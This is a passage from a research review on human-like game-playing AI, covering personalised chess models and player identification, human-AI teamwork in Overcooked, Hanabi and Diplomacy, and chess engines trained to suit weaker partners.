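| Maia4All | 20 | 51.3% | 53.2% | +1.9 |
| Maia4All | 200 | 51.3% | 53.5% | +2.2 |

Fine-tuning Maia on one player's games produced a gain of 4 to 5 points, but this took at least 20,000 games. With 5,000 games the gain was under 2 points, and with 1,000 the personal model was worse than the Maia model it started from, probably because it overfitted the small sample. Even 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and according to *Learning to Imitate with Less*, under 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

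The fine-tuned models can also identify players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran all 400 models on 100 games by one person and chose the one that predicted the most moves correctly. It was that player's own model 98% of the time. A gain of a few percentage points in accuracy is enough because it adds up over many moves. If 100 games contain 3,000 moves by the player, a model with 55% accuracy predicts 1,650 of them correctly and one with 50% accuracy predicts 1,500. Chance typically shifts each total by only about 27.

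Accuracy was 98.9% when the team used only blunders, meaning moves that lowered the player's winning chance by more than 10 percentage points. People's mistakes therefore seem to be at least as individual as their good moves. The team suggests that a coach could look for blunders that the personal model predicts and the general model doesn't. Other players tend to avoid these mistakes, so the pupil can probably learn to avoid them too. The team did not test this with learners.

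### Maia4All: starting from similar players

Maia4All, the model in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, needs only about 20 games from a player because it has already learned from others with thousands each. It builds on Maia-2, which represents 11 rating categories as vectors. Its developers chose the 100 most active players in each category as "prototypes" and gave each of the 1,100 their own vector. They then retrained the whole network on these players' games, so that it learned to respond to differences between individual players as well as between ratings.

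A second network compares a new player's moves with those of the prototypes. It picks the most similar prototypes and averages their vectors, giving more weight to closer matches, to produce a starting vector for the new player. Training then adjusts only the 128 numbers in that vector. With so few numbers to adjust, the model is less able to memorise a small sample.

Both stages improve accuracy. With 20 games, adjusting a vector in the ordinary Maia-2 raised accuracy only from 51.5% to 51.9%. In the retrained network, accuracy reached 52.5% when the vector started from the player's rating category and 53.2% when it started from similar prototypes.

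The developers call Maia4All 250 times more data-efficient than fine-tuning because 20 games gave about the same gain as 5,000 had before. That figure counts only the new player's games, not the thousands from the prototypes. The test players were also very active, and the developers had set aside their other games. Someone who has played only 20 games may be less consistent and harder to predict.

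### How much of it is openings or rating?

Chess players tend to repeat the same openings, so a model can seem to have learned a person's style when it has learned only their first few moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared their identification network with a simple method that used only five of a player's moves near the start of each game. The simple method identified 93% of players, and the full network identified 98%.

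Removing the openings from the test doesn't fully solve the problem, because different openings lead to different middlegames. A version of the network trained only on moves from 15 onwards identified 39% of 232 players, while the main version identified 99% from the same late moves. The main version had evidently learned which later positions go with whose openings. Still, 39% is far above the 0.4% expected from guessing, so some individual signal remains. On average, a player's king's-pawn games are as far from their own queen's-pawn games as from other people's games.

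Matilda, which adjusts Maia-3's predictions, gives a more direct estimate of how much knowing a player's identity improves prediction. Carlson gave each player a vector of 32 numbers, then compared predictions made using that vector with predictions made using a generic one. For players above 2500, the personal vector reduced the average loss by 0.41% and left accuracy at 62.8%. For club players the reduction was 1.1%, and it was largest for the weakest, who have the widest range of plausible moves. By the same measure, Maia4All improved on Maia-2 by about 3.5% with 20 games. Matilda may have less to gain because Maia-3 already receives exact ratings and the previous positions.

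Most of the benefit came early in the game. The personal vector reduced the loss by 1.35% in the first ten half-moves but made predictions slightly worse when players had under ten seconds left on the clock.

Carlson also checked whether the vectors simply measured playing strength. In a simple model, club players' vectors explained only 12% of the variation in their ratings. When he started new players from the average vector for their rating range, predictions improved at once, but the share of rating variation explained by the vectors rose to 48%. Some of the gain from a prototype start may therefore come from a better estimate of the player's strength. Maia4All's starting vectors also roughly form a line from weak players to strong ones.

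*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether models of two people would play each other as the real pair do. Hanna modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. He trained each model only on its player's games against people outside the group, withholding all 1,609 games the eight had played among themselves. Each pair of models then played 10,000 games, which Hanna compared with the real ones using total variation distance, where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

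One method used personal vectors to re-rank the base model's five most likely moves. This reduced the distance between the model's openings and the players' real ones from 0.555 to 0.437, but the distance for results (wins, draws and losses) stayed at 0.163. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight vectors to the eight names, the correct one matched the real openings best but ranked only 8,096th for results. Another method, which replaced the player's rating vector with a personal one, did slightly better on results and much worse on openings.

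These distances are partly due to small samples, since each pair had played only 25 to 131 real games. Even a perfect model would have shown a distance of about 0.32 for openings. Still, like the other experiments, this one suggests that models learn a person's choice of openings most easily.

### Copying the strongest players

Strong players also depart from Maia-3's predictions because they calculate. Carlson trained two versions of Matilda that differed only in whether they received Stockfish's scores. Above a rating of 2800, the version without the scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so most of the other version's gain came from the engine's calculations rather than the extra training games. The scores made predictions better when the human played the engine's best move, but slightly worse when the human played another move.

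Carlson repeated the test in Go, using KataGo's Human SL instead of Maia-3. Search reduced the loss by 1.8% for professionals in 2014–15 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025, but had no measurable effect for amateurs. The earlier professionals played before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so they cannot have been repeating moves learned from strong engines. The comparison with amateurs is less certain because Carlson searched their positions less thoroughly. Personal vectors added nothing in Go, but each professional had only three training games and each amateur had seven or eight.

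Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) modelled 16 famous players in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*. They call all 16 world champions, although only eight held the title. Giving each player a personal vector in Maia-2 raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a search of 100 simulations cut it to 26.3%, a much larger drop than in earlier attempts to add search to Maia.

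But by the team's own measure of style, the version with search was closer to the real players. They compressed the boards before and after each move into a point on a plane, divided the plane into a 15-by-15 grid, and compared how often the player's and the model's moves fell in each square. The distance between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. It averaged 0.141 without search and 0.101 with it.

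This is weak evidence that search captures style. On such a coarse grid, a model can match the distribution while choosing different moves in most positions, and the team warns that search may simply smooth out the differences. Two sets of games by the same player were 0.046 apart on average, and the two most similar players were 0.101 apart. On average, therefore, the model with search was about as far from the person it imitated as that person might be from another player with a similar style.

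### The ethics of copying a named person

*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) discusses what could go wrong when a model imitates a specific person in new situations. In chess, the most obvious use is preparing for an opponent. A player could practise against a copy of a future opponent as often as they liked, take back moves to try others, or have a strong engine search the copy for weaknesses. The opponent would not have agreed to this and might not know about it.

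Chess players already study their opponents' published games to prepare. A copy of an opponent also responds in positions the opponent has never reached, and it saves players the work of finding patterns in old games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues say nobody knows yet whether practising against a copy works better than ordinary preparation. If it does, players without access to one will be at a disadvantage.

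A copy can also affect a player's reputation and income. If it plays badly or loses a publicised match, people may think less of the player, especially if the copy is usually accurate. Champions have charged up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and a convincing copy could reduce demand for these games.

The case for these models is strongest when the person being copied wants one. A popular coach could let many pupils practise against a copy at once, charge less for it than for a real game, and keep the income. A learner could use a model of their own play to find recurring mistakes. Copies of past champions could also play matches that never happened, such as Bobby Fischer's cancelled 1975 title defence against Anatoly Karpov, though nobody could check whether the result was realistic.

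For now, identifying a player is a more immediate risk than imitating one. A personal model predicts a player's moves only a few percentage points more accurately than a general one, so someone who practises against it is mostly facing a typical player of that strength who uses the same openings. But 100 games are enough to identify most amateurs among thousands of players, which could link an anonymous account to its owner's main one. Playing different openings on each account would help, although players would have to give up the openings they know best. The researchers argue that chess is a good place to study identification because the stakes are fairly low, and people should know how much their choices reveal before anyone applies similar methods to driving or phone-location records.

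## Do people do better with a human-like teammate?

A model that predicts what a person will do next should help that person's teammate. Chess and Go are contests, so they can't test this directly. The evidence comes from three games in which people need partners: the cooking game Overcooked, the card game Hanabi, and Diplomacy, where players compete but seldom succeed without allies. In most of the experiments, the game-playing program, called an agent, has trained with a partner that imitates people, rather than imitating people itself.

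### Private conventions

An agent that trains only with copies of itself can become superhuman at a competitive game and still be a poor teammate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why with two small games, in which the agent goes left or right and then a person does. In the competitive game, the agent goes right, where it will get 3 points if the opponent replies well, but the opponent makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, where both players receive the same points, the agent goes left, where the best reply is worth 8, but the person chooses the other branch and both get 1, the worst possible result. The agent benefits when an opponent makes a mistake, but a partner's mistake lowers the score they share, especially if the agent has not planned for it.

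Self-play also produces private conventions, which are signals that only agents trained together understand. In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. The cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5. The team builds a pile for each colour in ascending order and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token on a hint. A hint names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The third wrongly played card ends the game, and in most of the research the team then scores zero.

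Carroll and colleagues describe agents that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card is playable. Suppose that card is a playable blue 1, two older cards are red, and the agent gives the hint "red". A partner from the same training run would play the blue 1 and score, but a person would assume that the hint was about the red cards and might play one of them by mistake.

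Such a signal can start by accident. Early in training, the agents act almost at random. If one happens to say "red" when its partner's newest card is playable, and the partner plays that card, the team scores and training makes both actions more likely. The hint then becomes a slightly more reliable sign that the newest card is playable, so the partner learns to follow it more often. Any colour would have worked, so two agents from separate training runs may settle on different ones. A full set of colour signals can be relabelled in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, all of which score equally well in self-play.

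*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for agents paired with different partners.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | not tested |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not tested |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

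ACHA and SAD play almost perfectly with themselves but score almost nothing with other agents. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports the same drop in scores when learning agents from separate training runs play together. The extra task of predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was playable almost completely solved this problem, but the agent still did badly with people. Other-Play, a training method that blocks signals based on an arbitrary choice of colour, did better. The scores with people come from a small test. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that teams in this test kept their points after the third mistake, so the scores may be too high.

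### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues tried to prevent private conventions by giving the agent a human-like partner during training. They built a simplified Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the team recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained an imitation model on them. They then used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score, to train an agent with the imitation model as its partner.

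In the test with people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with a single agent. One group played with the agent trained with the human model, another with a self-play agent, and the third with an agent from population-based training, in which several agents train with one another. People scored significantly more with the agent trained with the human model than with either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and roughly level with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. In some kitchens, people also scored more with it than pairs of people did together. The experiment did not compare which agents people preferred.

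The self-play agents' failures were easy to see. In a kitchen with two pots, one agent used only the top pot and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually went round in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model used both pots and could either lead or follow. People also learned to work around an agent's habits during a game, which probably reduced this agent's advantage over the self-play agents.

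Carroll and colleagues also tested the imitation model as a teammate, but only with a second imitation model standing in for a person. It generally scored higher than the self-play agents but lower than the agent trained to work with it, which had learned to respond to human-like play rather than copy it.

Carroll and colleagues' result has another possible explanation. An imitation model behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so it may have prepared its partner for a wider range of situations. If so, the training partner didn't need to resemble people. They thought this unlikely because population-based training, which should also make an agent more robust, had not helped. But their population had only three agents, which may have learned to play alike.

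### Varied partners instead of human data

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tests the robustness explanation better. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, starts with 32 self-play agents trained separately from different random starting points. It keeps three copies of each: one untrained, one at half its final score, and one fully trained. A new agent then learns to do as well as possible with all 96 partners. Because those partners no longer change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Separate training gives the partners different conventions, and the earlier copies are less skilled.

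The team recruited 114 people online to each play 20 one-minute games of Overcooked. Each person played with agents from all the training methods, earned 10 cents for every dish served, and said after every two games which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served significantly more dishes than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together, or an agent trained with a human model by Carroll and colleagues' method. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of these, though the preference over the agent trained with the human model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

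Including less skilled partners was essential, evidently because an agent that trains only with experts learns little about helping someone who makes mistakes. When Strouse and colleagues trained only with the finished copies, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation model and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. People also served far fewer dishes with this version. Using partners with different network designs raised deliveries with the imitation model only to 7.0.

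Fictitious Co-Play used no human games, yet the resulting agent divided its work between two pots about as evenly as people did. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Robustness can therefore produce some likeness to people as a by-product, so a good partner's likeness to people doesn't prove that the likeness made it good.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human model, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, while the earlier experiment had about 16. A better model might have produced a better partner. Still, the experiment showed that an agent can work well with people in Overcooked without learning from human play.

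Training an agent with partners of varied skill doesn't expose it to everything that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored this preference and added onions, producing soups that nobody had ordered. Its training partners differed in skill, but all were trained to maximise the same score, so none of them favoured tomatoes.

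*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study in which 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four agents. Only CoMeDi, an agent trained with deliberately different conventions, beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). To learn whether CoMeDi had found the convention that people use or could handle a wider range of situations, the researchers examined 5,000 situations from its games with people. In 47% of them, one convention was more than 50% likely. In the rest, none was, so handling a wider range of situations may have mattered more than finding the right convention.

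### The same score, different preferences

In their 2021 Hanabi study, Siu and colleagues measured scores and preferences separately. Each of the 29 participants played three games with SmartBot, whose hand-written rules use common human conventions, and three with Other-Play. They didn't know which agent was which, and the order varied between participants.

Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71). Practice had a larger effect, raising scores by about five points from the first set of three games to the second. But when asked to compare the agents directly, participants favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood better. They were divided on the eighth, mental workload.

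Three participants reached 24 points with Other-Play, yet all three still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. One participant said of Other-Play's response to hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

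SmartBot and Other-Play differ in more than their likeness to people, so the preference could have had another cause. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same group, had 241 people play Hanabi with eight agents. This time people rated SmartBot and Other-Play about the same. Off-belief agents, which learn without any human games, got some of the best teamwork ratings. The first off-belief agent takes hints literally, using only what the rules of the game reveal. Each later one learns to play with a partner like the one before it, which leaves little room for accidental signals.

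The team's score again only weakly predicted how much people liked an agent. Measures of whether the agent's moves looked sensible, such as how often it discarded a card it already knew was playable, were better predictors. People may therefore like human conventions partly because agents that follow them seldom make moves that look foolish. The 2025 study left out agents that imitate people because their developers had not released them, so it doesn't show how people would have rated those agents.

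The clearest evidence that human data improves people's experience comes from Overcooked. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people clearly preferred the agent trained with a human model to the one from the population of 32 (p = 0.003), though they served about as many dishes with each. The study used a single question about preference and the 2021 Hanabi study a long questionnaire, so the results are hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes an effort to develop standard scales for how cooperative a partner seems. In one of the studies behind it, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

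### Partners for beginners and experts

Hu and colleagues also used a model of people to train a partner, but they wanted the model to cover different skill levels. They began with an imitation model trained on about 240,000 Hanabi games from the website BoardGameArena. To represent stronger players, they added KL-regularised search, which Jacob and colleagues had used to make imitation models stronger while keeping them human-like. They varied the KL penalty to generate games at several skill levels, then trained a new human model on those games.

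Their agent, piKL3, learned to play well with this model under a penalty for departing too far from human play. It also searched before each move to avoid serious mistakes in situations its training had not covered. For comparison, they trained a simpler agent, BR-BC, with the original imitation model and no penalty, as Carroll and colleagues had done.

In the first experiment, 56 people each played one game with piKL3, one with BR-BC and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours, in random order. To hide the partners' identities, the experiment used random usernames and the agents waited before moving. The participants rated their own skill.

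| Participants | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers (2) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate players (23) | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts (14) | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| All (56) | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Beginners and intermediate players scored lower with a human expert than with either agent, even though no agent could be more human-like than a person. The 40 players in these two groups averaged 12.3 with an expert and 17.5 with BR-BC. The difference of 5.2 points is more than twice its standard error of about 2.2, although the groups are small and each person played only one game with each partner. Experts, by contrast, scored highest with another expert.

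Expert Hanabi players learn shared conventions from forums and discussion groups. These help when both players know them but can confuse a beginner. The agents had learned from the games of a broad population, so they were probably better prepared to play with ordinary players. A human partner is therefore not always a good one, since two people may not share the same conventions.

In the second experiment, experts played up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with BR-BC, and reached a perfect score in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with BR-BC. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.097 and 0.058). Modelling stronger players and staying close to human play may help with experts, but the two agents differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of either.

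### Finding allies in Diplomacy

Players in Diplomacy can help an ally by ordering their units to support the ally's attack or defence. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports on 200 games of the version without messages, in which players can show their intentions only through their moves. Each game had one agent and six people. The 62 participants knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was.

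Four agents played 50 games each. DORA trained by self-play alone, and BRBot learned to do well against imitation models. The two versions of Diplodocus trained by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play, and this penalty could be weaker in the Low version than in the High one. The rankings cover the 43 people and agents who played at least five games, and the Elo ratings apply only to this tournament.

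| Agent | Average score | Elo rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 181 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | −20 | 32 |

An equal share among seven players is about 14%, so DORA did slightly worse than average. The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the gap between DORA and Diplodocus is convincing, but the order of Diplodocus and BRBot is uncertain. DORA's method had earlier produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, where nobody needs allies.

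Starting from human play was not enough to keep an agent compatible with people. Another self-play agent, DNVI, began with a network trained on human games but drifted away from human play during training. It scored 15% against a varied set of agents, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Diplodocus kept a model of human play throughout training. It allowed for other players who followed that model closely or loosely, but its own moves incurred only a very small penalty for departing from it. Like Carroll and colleagues' agent, it prepared for human-like partners but was not restricted to playing like them.

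A Diplomacy score depends on tactics as well as cooperation, so Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they most wanted to cooperate with. One of them thought Diplodocus-High was the most human-like agent and wanted to work with it least, describing its play as "practical" and "boring". Each of the other two most wanted to cooperate with the agent they found most human-like, but one chose Diplodocus-High and the other Diplodocus-Low, so even experts who want a human-like ally may disagree about which agent that is.

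### When varied partners are not enough

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, compared training methods with and without human data in Hanabi. To avoid the cost of recruiting people for every test, they built stand-ins for human players. They trained models to imitate play from more than 100,000 two-player games on hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. The stand-ins' most likely move matched the human's 63% of the time.

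Other developers can train on a public sample of 1,858 two-player games and must then play 1,000 games with the stand-ins. The table gives the average score and the loss when predicting human moves (a lower loss is better).

| Agent | Human games used | Score with stand-ins | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief agent | none | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Agent trained with an imitation model | 1,858 | 19.4 | 10.82 |
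| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| Imitation model | 1,858 | 2.1 | 0.86 |

The imitation model was the best predictor in the table and by far the worst partner. Its median score was zero, so at least half its games ended with three wrongly played cards. An imitation model can predict most moves correctly and still play badly after an unusual one. The stand-ins, trained with far more data and additional self-play, avoided this problem and averaged 22.8 points with each other.

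By contrast, the agent trained with an imitation model was a good partner but predicted human moves very poorly. Its prediction loss exaggerates how strangely it played, because this measure heavily penalises overconfidence. Still, the table shows that an agent can be a good partner without predicting human moves well.

Fictitious Co-Play, which had done well in Overcooked, scored only 14.0, even though its agent had trained with 144 partners. Language models did no better in the two-player game. DeepSeek-R1, which had no special training in Hanabi, scored 5.4, or 9.9 when its instructions included the human conventions. It is much weaker than today's models, so its scores are weak evidence of what they could do.

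These results depend on how well the stand-ins represent people. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the stand-ins in games with people, who might change their habits in response to a new partner. All the human games came from players who use one family of conventions. The public sample averages 23.4 points, compared with 15.9 in Hu and colleagues' data, so the challenge tests how well an agent works with skilled players from one community, and beginners might need a different partner.

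### Likeness or robustness?

Only two of these experiments reasonably compare learning from human play with learning from varied partners. In Overcooked, the agent trained with varied partners did better with real people. In the Hanabi challenge, the agent trained with an imitation model did better with stand-ins for people. Hu and colleagues' agents both used human data, and Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament had no agent that trained with varied partners but without human data.

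The number of possible conventions could explain the different results. Cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen can go clockwise or anticlockwise. If 32 partners each pick a direction at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is about one in two billion, so the new agent will almost certainly learn to handle both. Strouse and colleagues found that adding partners beyond 32 hardly improved performance. In Hanabi, a single set of colour signals has 120 versions, and agents can invent many such sets, so even 144 partners may never use the conventions that people do.

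Human data is an efficient way to find those conventions. An agent trained with an imitation model of all 101,096 two-player games scored 22.6 in the Hanabi challenge. But the off-belief agent scored 21.0 without any human games, by avoiding arbitrary signals instead of learning human ones. A teammate therefore seems to need robustness most, and training with human-like partners is one of several ways to get it. It may be the best way when there are many conventions and people already share some of them.

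These results don't show that the agent itself should play like a person. None of the experiments paired people with a pure imitation model, and such models did worse with stand-ins than agents trained to work with them. The case for human-like behaviour is stronger for people's preferences, because they may dislike an agent that helps them score well if its moves make no sense to them. But the off-belief agents suggest that sensible play that is easy to understand may be enough to satisfy people.

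### Does the partner's skill matter?

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence on skill, because they tested the same agents with beginners, intermediate players and experts. The best partner differed between beginners and experts. But participants judged their own level, and experts and beginners also know different conventions, so it is unclear whether ability or conventions explain the result. Strouse and colleagues varied the skill of the agent's training partners and found a large benefit for people who played with the agent, but they did not report how the benefit varied with a person's own skill.

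No experiment in these games set an agent to a person's level and compared it with a stronger version of the same agent, so the benefits of a skill-matched teammate remain untested. Hu and colleagues had a model that could be used for such a test, since its human-like play became stronger as they lowered the penalty. But its average score with copies of itself rose only from 21.8 points at the highest penalty to 22.7 at the lowest, so a version for beginners would need a much wider range. Hu's team used the model to train piKL3 and never paired the model itself with people.

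## Can a strong engine be trained to suit a weaker partner?

A strong chess engine may aim for a position where only one move wins. If a weaker partner plays next and misses that move, the engine's good play is wasted. An engine that avoids such positions is a little weaker when it plays alone but may win more games as part of a team. Hamade and colleagues built engines that play this way and tested them with much weaker partners.

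### Two forms of team chess

In the tag-team game, a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two can't consult each other. Hamade and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that may hand control back to the driver at any moment.

In hand and brain, a variant that people also play, the strong engine (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak engine (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker player, he often names a piece that suits his partner instead of the objectively best one.

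Maia 1100 was the weak partner on both teams, and Leela was the strong partner on the opposing team. Hamade and colleagues limited Leela to 1,500 search nodes per move, but its estimated rating was still about 3050. In hand and brain, Maia sampled its moves from its predicted probabilities, so the brain could not predict Maia's move with certainty.

### Three ways to allow for a weaker partner

The simplest of the three agents adds Monte Carlo tree search to Maia 1100 and doesn't need a superhuman engine. The search uses Maia's policy and values, so it mainly explores moves that weak players make and favours positions from which such players tend to win.

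The look-ahead agent calculates what its partner is likely to do. In hand and brain, it takes Maia's probabilities for the moves with each type of piece, uses a short Leela search to estimate the winning chance after each move, and averages the results. Suppose the best knight move gives a winning chance of 0.70, but the partner finds it only 40% of the time and otherwise plays a knight move worth 0.30. If the brain names the rook instead, the partner plays a move worth 0.58 nine times in ten and one worth 0.50 otherwise. The expected winning chances are

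knight: 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.46

rook: 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.57

An engine that assumed perfect play from its partner would name the knight, but the rook is the better instruction.

In the tag-team game, the agent looks two half-moves beyond its own, to the opponent's reply and its team's next move. The two coin flips can come out in four equally likely ways, so the value of a candidate move is

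(w_SS + w_SW + w_WS + w_WW)/4

Here w is the winning chance. The first letter is the opponent who replies, strong (S) or weak (W), and the second is the partner who then moves. The agent needs a model of each of the other three engines. The calculation is slow, so the agent compares only five candidate moves.

To make the fine-tuned agent, Hamade and colleagues generated 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia and trained Leela further on them. Maia's mistakes affect the results of these games, so the network learns how well a mixed team does from each position, which may differ from how well Leela would do alone.

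### Weaker engines, stronger teams

The table gives each engine's share of the points (%). In the team games, both it and Leela had Maia 1100 as a partner.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Fine-tuned Leela | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| Maia without search | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

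The ordinary-chess scores for the look-ahead agent and fine-tuned Leela are for their tag-team versions. The hand-and-brain version of fine-tuned Leela scored 4.5%.

All three agents beat Leela in both team games, although Leela won nearly all their ordinary games. The most striking case is Maia with search, which scored 0.5% against Leela in ordinary games but 60% as the brain of a team.

Maia without search, the engine most like the weak partner, lost badly in both games. Hamade and colleagues also tested Maia without a brain, playing its own moves against Leela and its hand, and it scored 40%. A strong brain's instructions therefore help, even though they sometimes force the hand to play a move it can't evaluate well.

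To see where the gains came from, the researchers measured how much each move lowered its side's chance of winning. In the look-ahead agent's tag-team games, the agent lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela lost 1.16. Maia lost 3.37 points per move as the agent's partner, compared with 4.21 as Leela's. This 0.84-point improvement in Maia's moves was four times the 0.21 points the agent gave up on its own.

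Another version of fine-tuned Leela had more games to learn from, but it learned only from Leela's moves in the mixed games, not Maia's. Its score against Leela in ordinary chess rose to 36.5%, but its tag-team score fell to 52%. Learning to predict the weaker partner's moves apparently improved the engine's tag-team play but hurt its ordinary chess.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

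The gap between the two Maias has two possible causes. The look-ahead agent may leave its own partner positions that are easy to play. It may also give the Maia on the other team problems that a weak player gets wrong.

Hamade and colleagues compared the opposing Maia's mistakes after the look-ahead agent's moves with its mistakes after moves by the agent's partner, because the two teams face different positions and comparing their mistakes directly would be misleading. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more after the agent's moves. Leela had no such effect on its weak opponent.

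By a similar comparison, the agent's moves also improved its partner's next move, by 1.88 points when Leela played in between but by only 0.61 when the opposing Maia did. The researchers think the agent favored moves that tricked the opposing Maia when it had the chance.

Hamade and colleagues then built a version that looked only at the opponent's next move, so it could trick the opponent but not deliberately help its partner. This version scored 62.5%. Another version assumed Leela would always reply, so it had no reason to set traps for Maia, and it scored 57.0%. By the Elo formula, these scores correspond to leads of about 89 and 49 points, compared with 119 for the full agent.

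Tricking also explains much of the success that Maia with search had as a brain. Its hand played slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen freely. But after this brain overruled its hand's choice of piece, the opponents lost an average of 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same. Only the look-ahead agent improved its hand's moves, by an average of 0.3 points.

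The 57.0% is more relevant than the 66.5% to someone who wants an AI teammate, because a doctor or programmer usually has no weak opponent for the AI to trick.

### When the partner is not the expected one

The look-ahead agent had an unrealistic advantage in these experiments because it modeled its partner with an exact copy of that partner. Maia predicts only about half of a real person's moves. Hamade and colleagues therefore tested their agents with partners they had not been built for, starting with a Maia of a different level. A score above 50% means the agent's team still beat Leela's.

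| Agent | Game | Built for Maia 1100, playing with Maia 1900 | Built for Maia 1900, playing with Maia 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia with search | Tag team | 41.5% | 51.0% |
| Look-ahead | Tag team | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Fine-tuned Leela | Tag team | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Maia with search | Hand and brain | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| Look-ahead | Hand and brain | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| Fine-tuned Leela | Hand and brain | 37.5% | 54.0% |

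Agents built for the stronger partner, Maia 1900, won all six comparisons when paired with the weaker Maia 1100, while agents built for Maia 1100 won only three of six with Maia 1900. Hamade and colleagues suggest that an agent built for Maia 1100 plays bad moves to set traps, and that these moves backfire when Maia 1900 avoids the traps. If people behave similarly, a developer who is unsure of a partner's level should guess too high rather than too low.

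The next test paired the look-ahead agent with 23 of the models fine-tuned on individual Lichess players. The agent predicted each partner's moves using the standard Maia closest to that player's rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it was significantly ahead with 18 of the 23 partners.

For two other players, replacing a standard Maia with the player's own model raised the agent's score from 57% to 68% for one and from 53% to 66.5% for the other. Most of the advantage therefore depended on having the right model. The higher scores would probably fall with real people, because the partner was again an exact copy of the model that the agent used to predict it.

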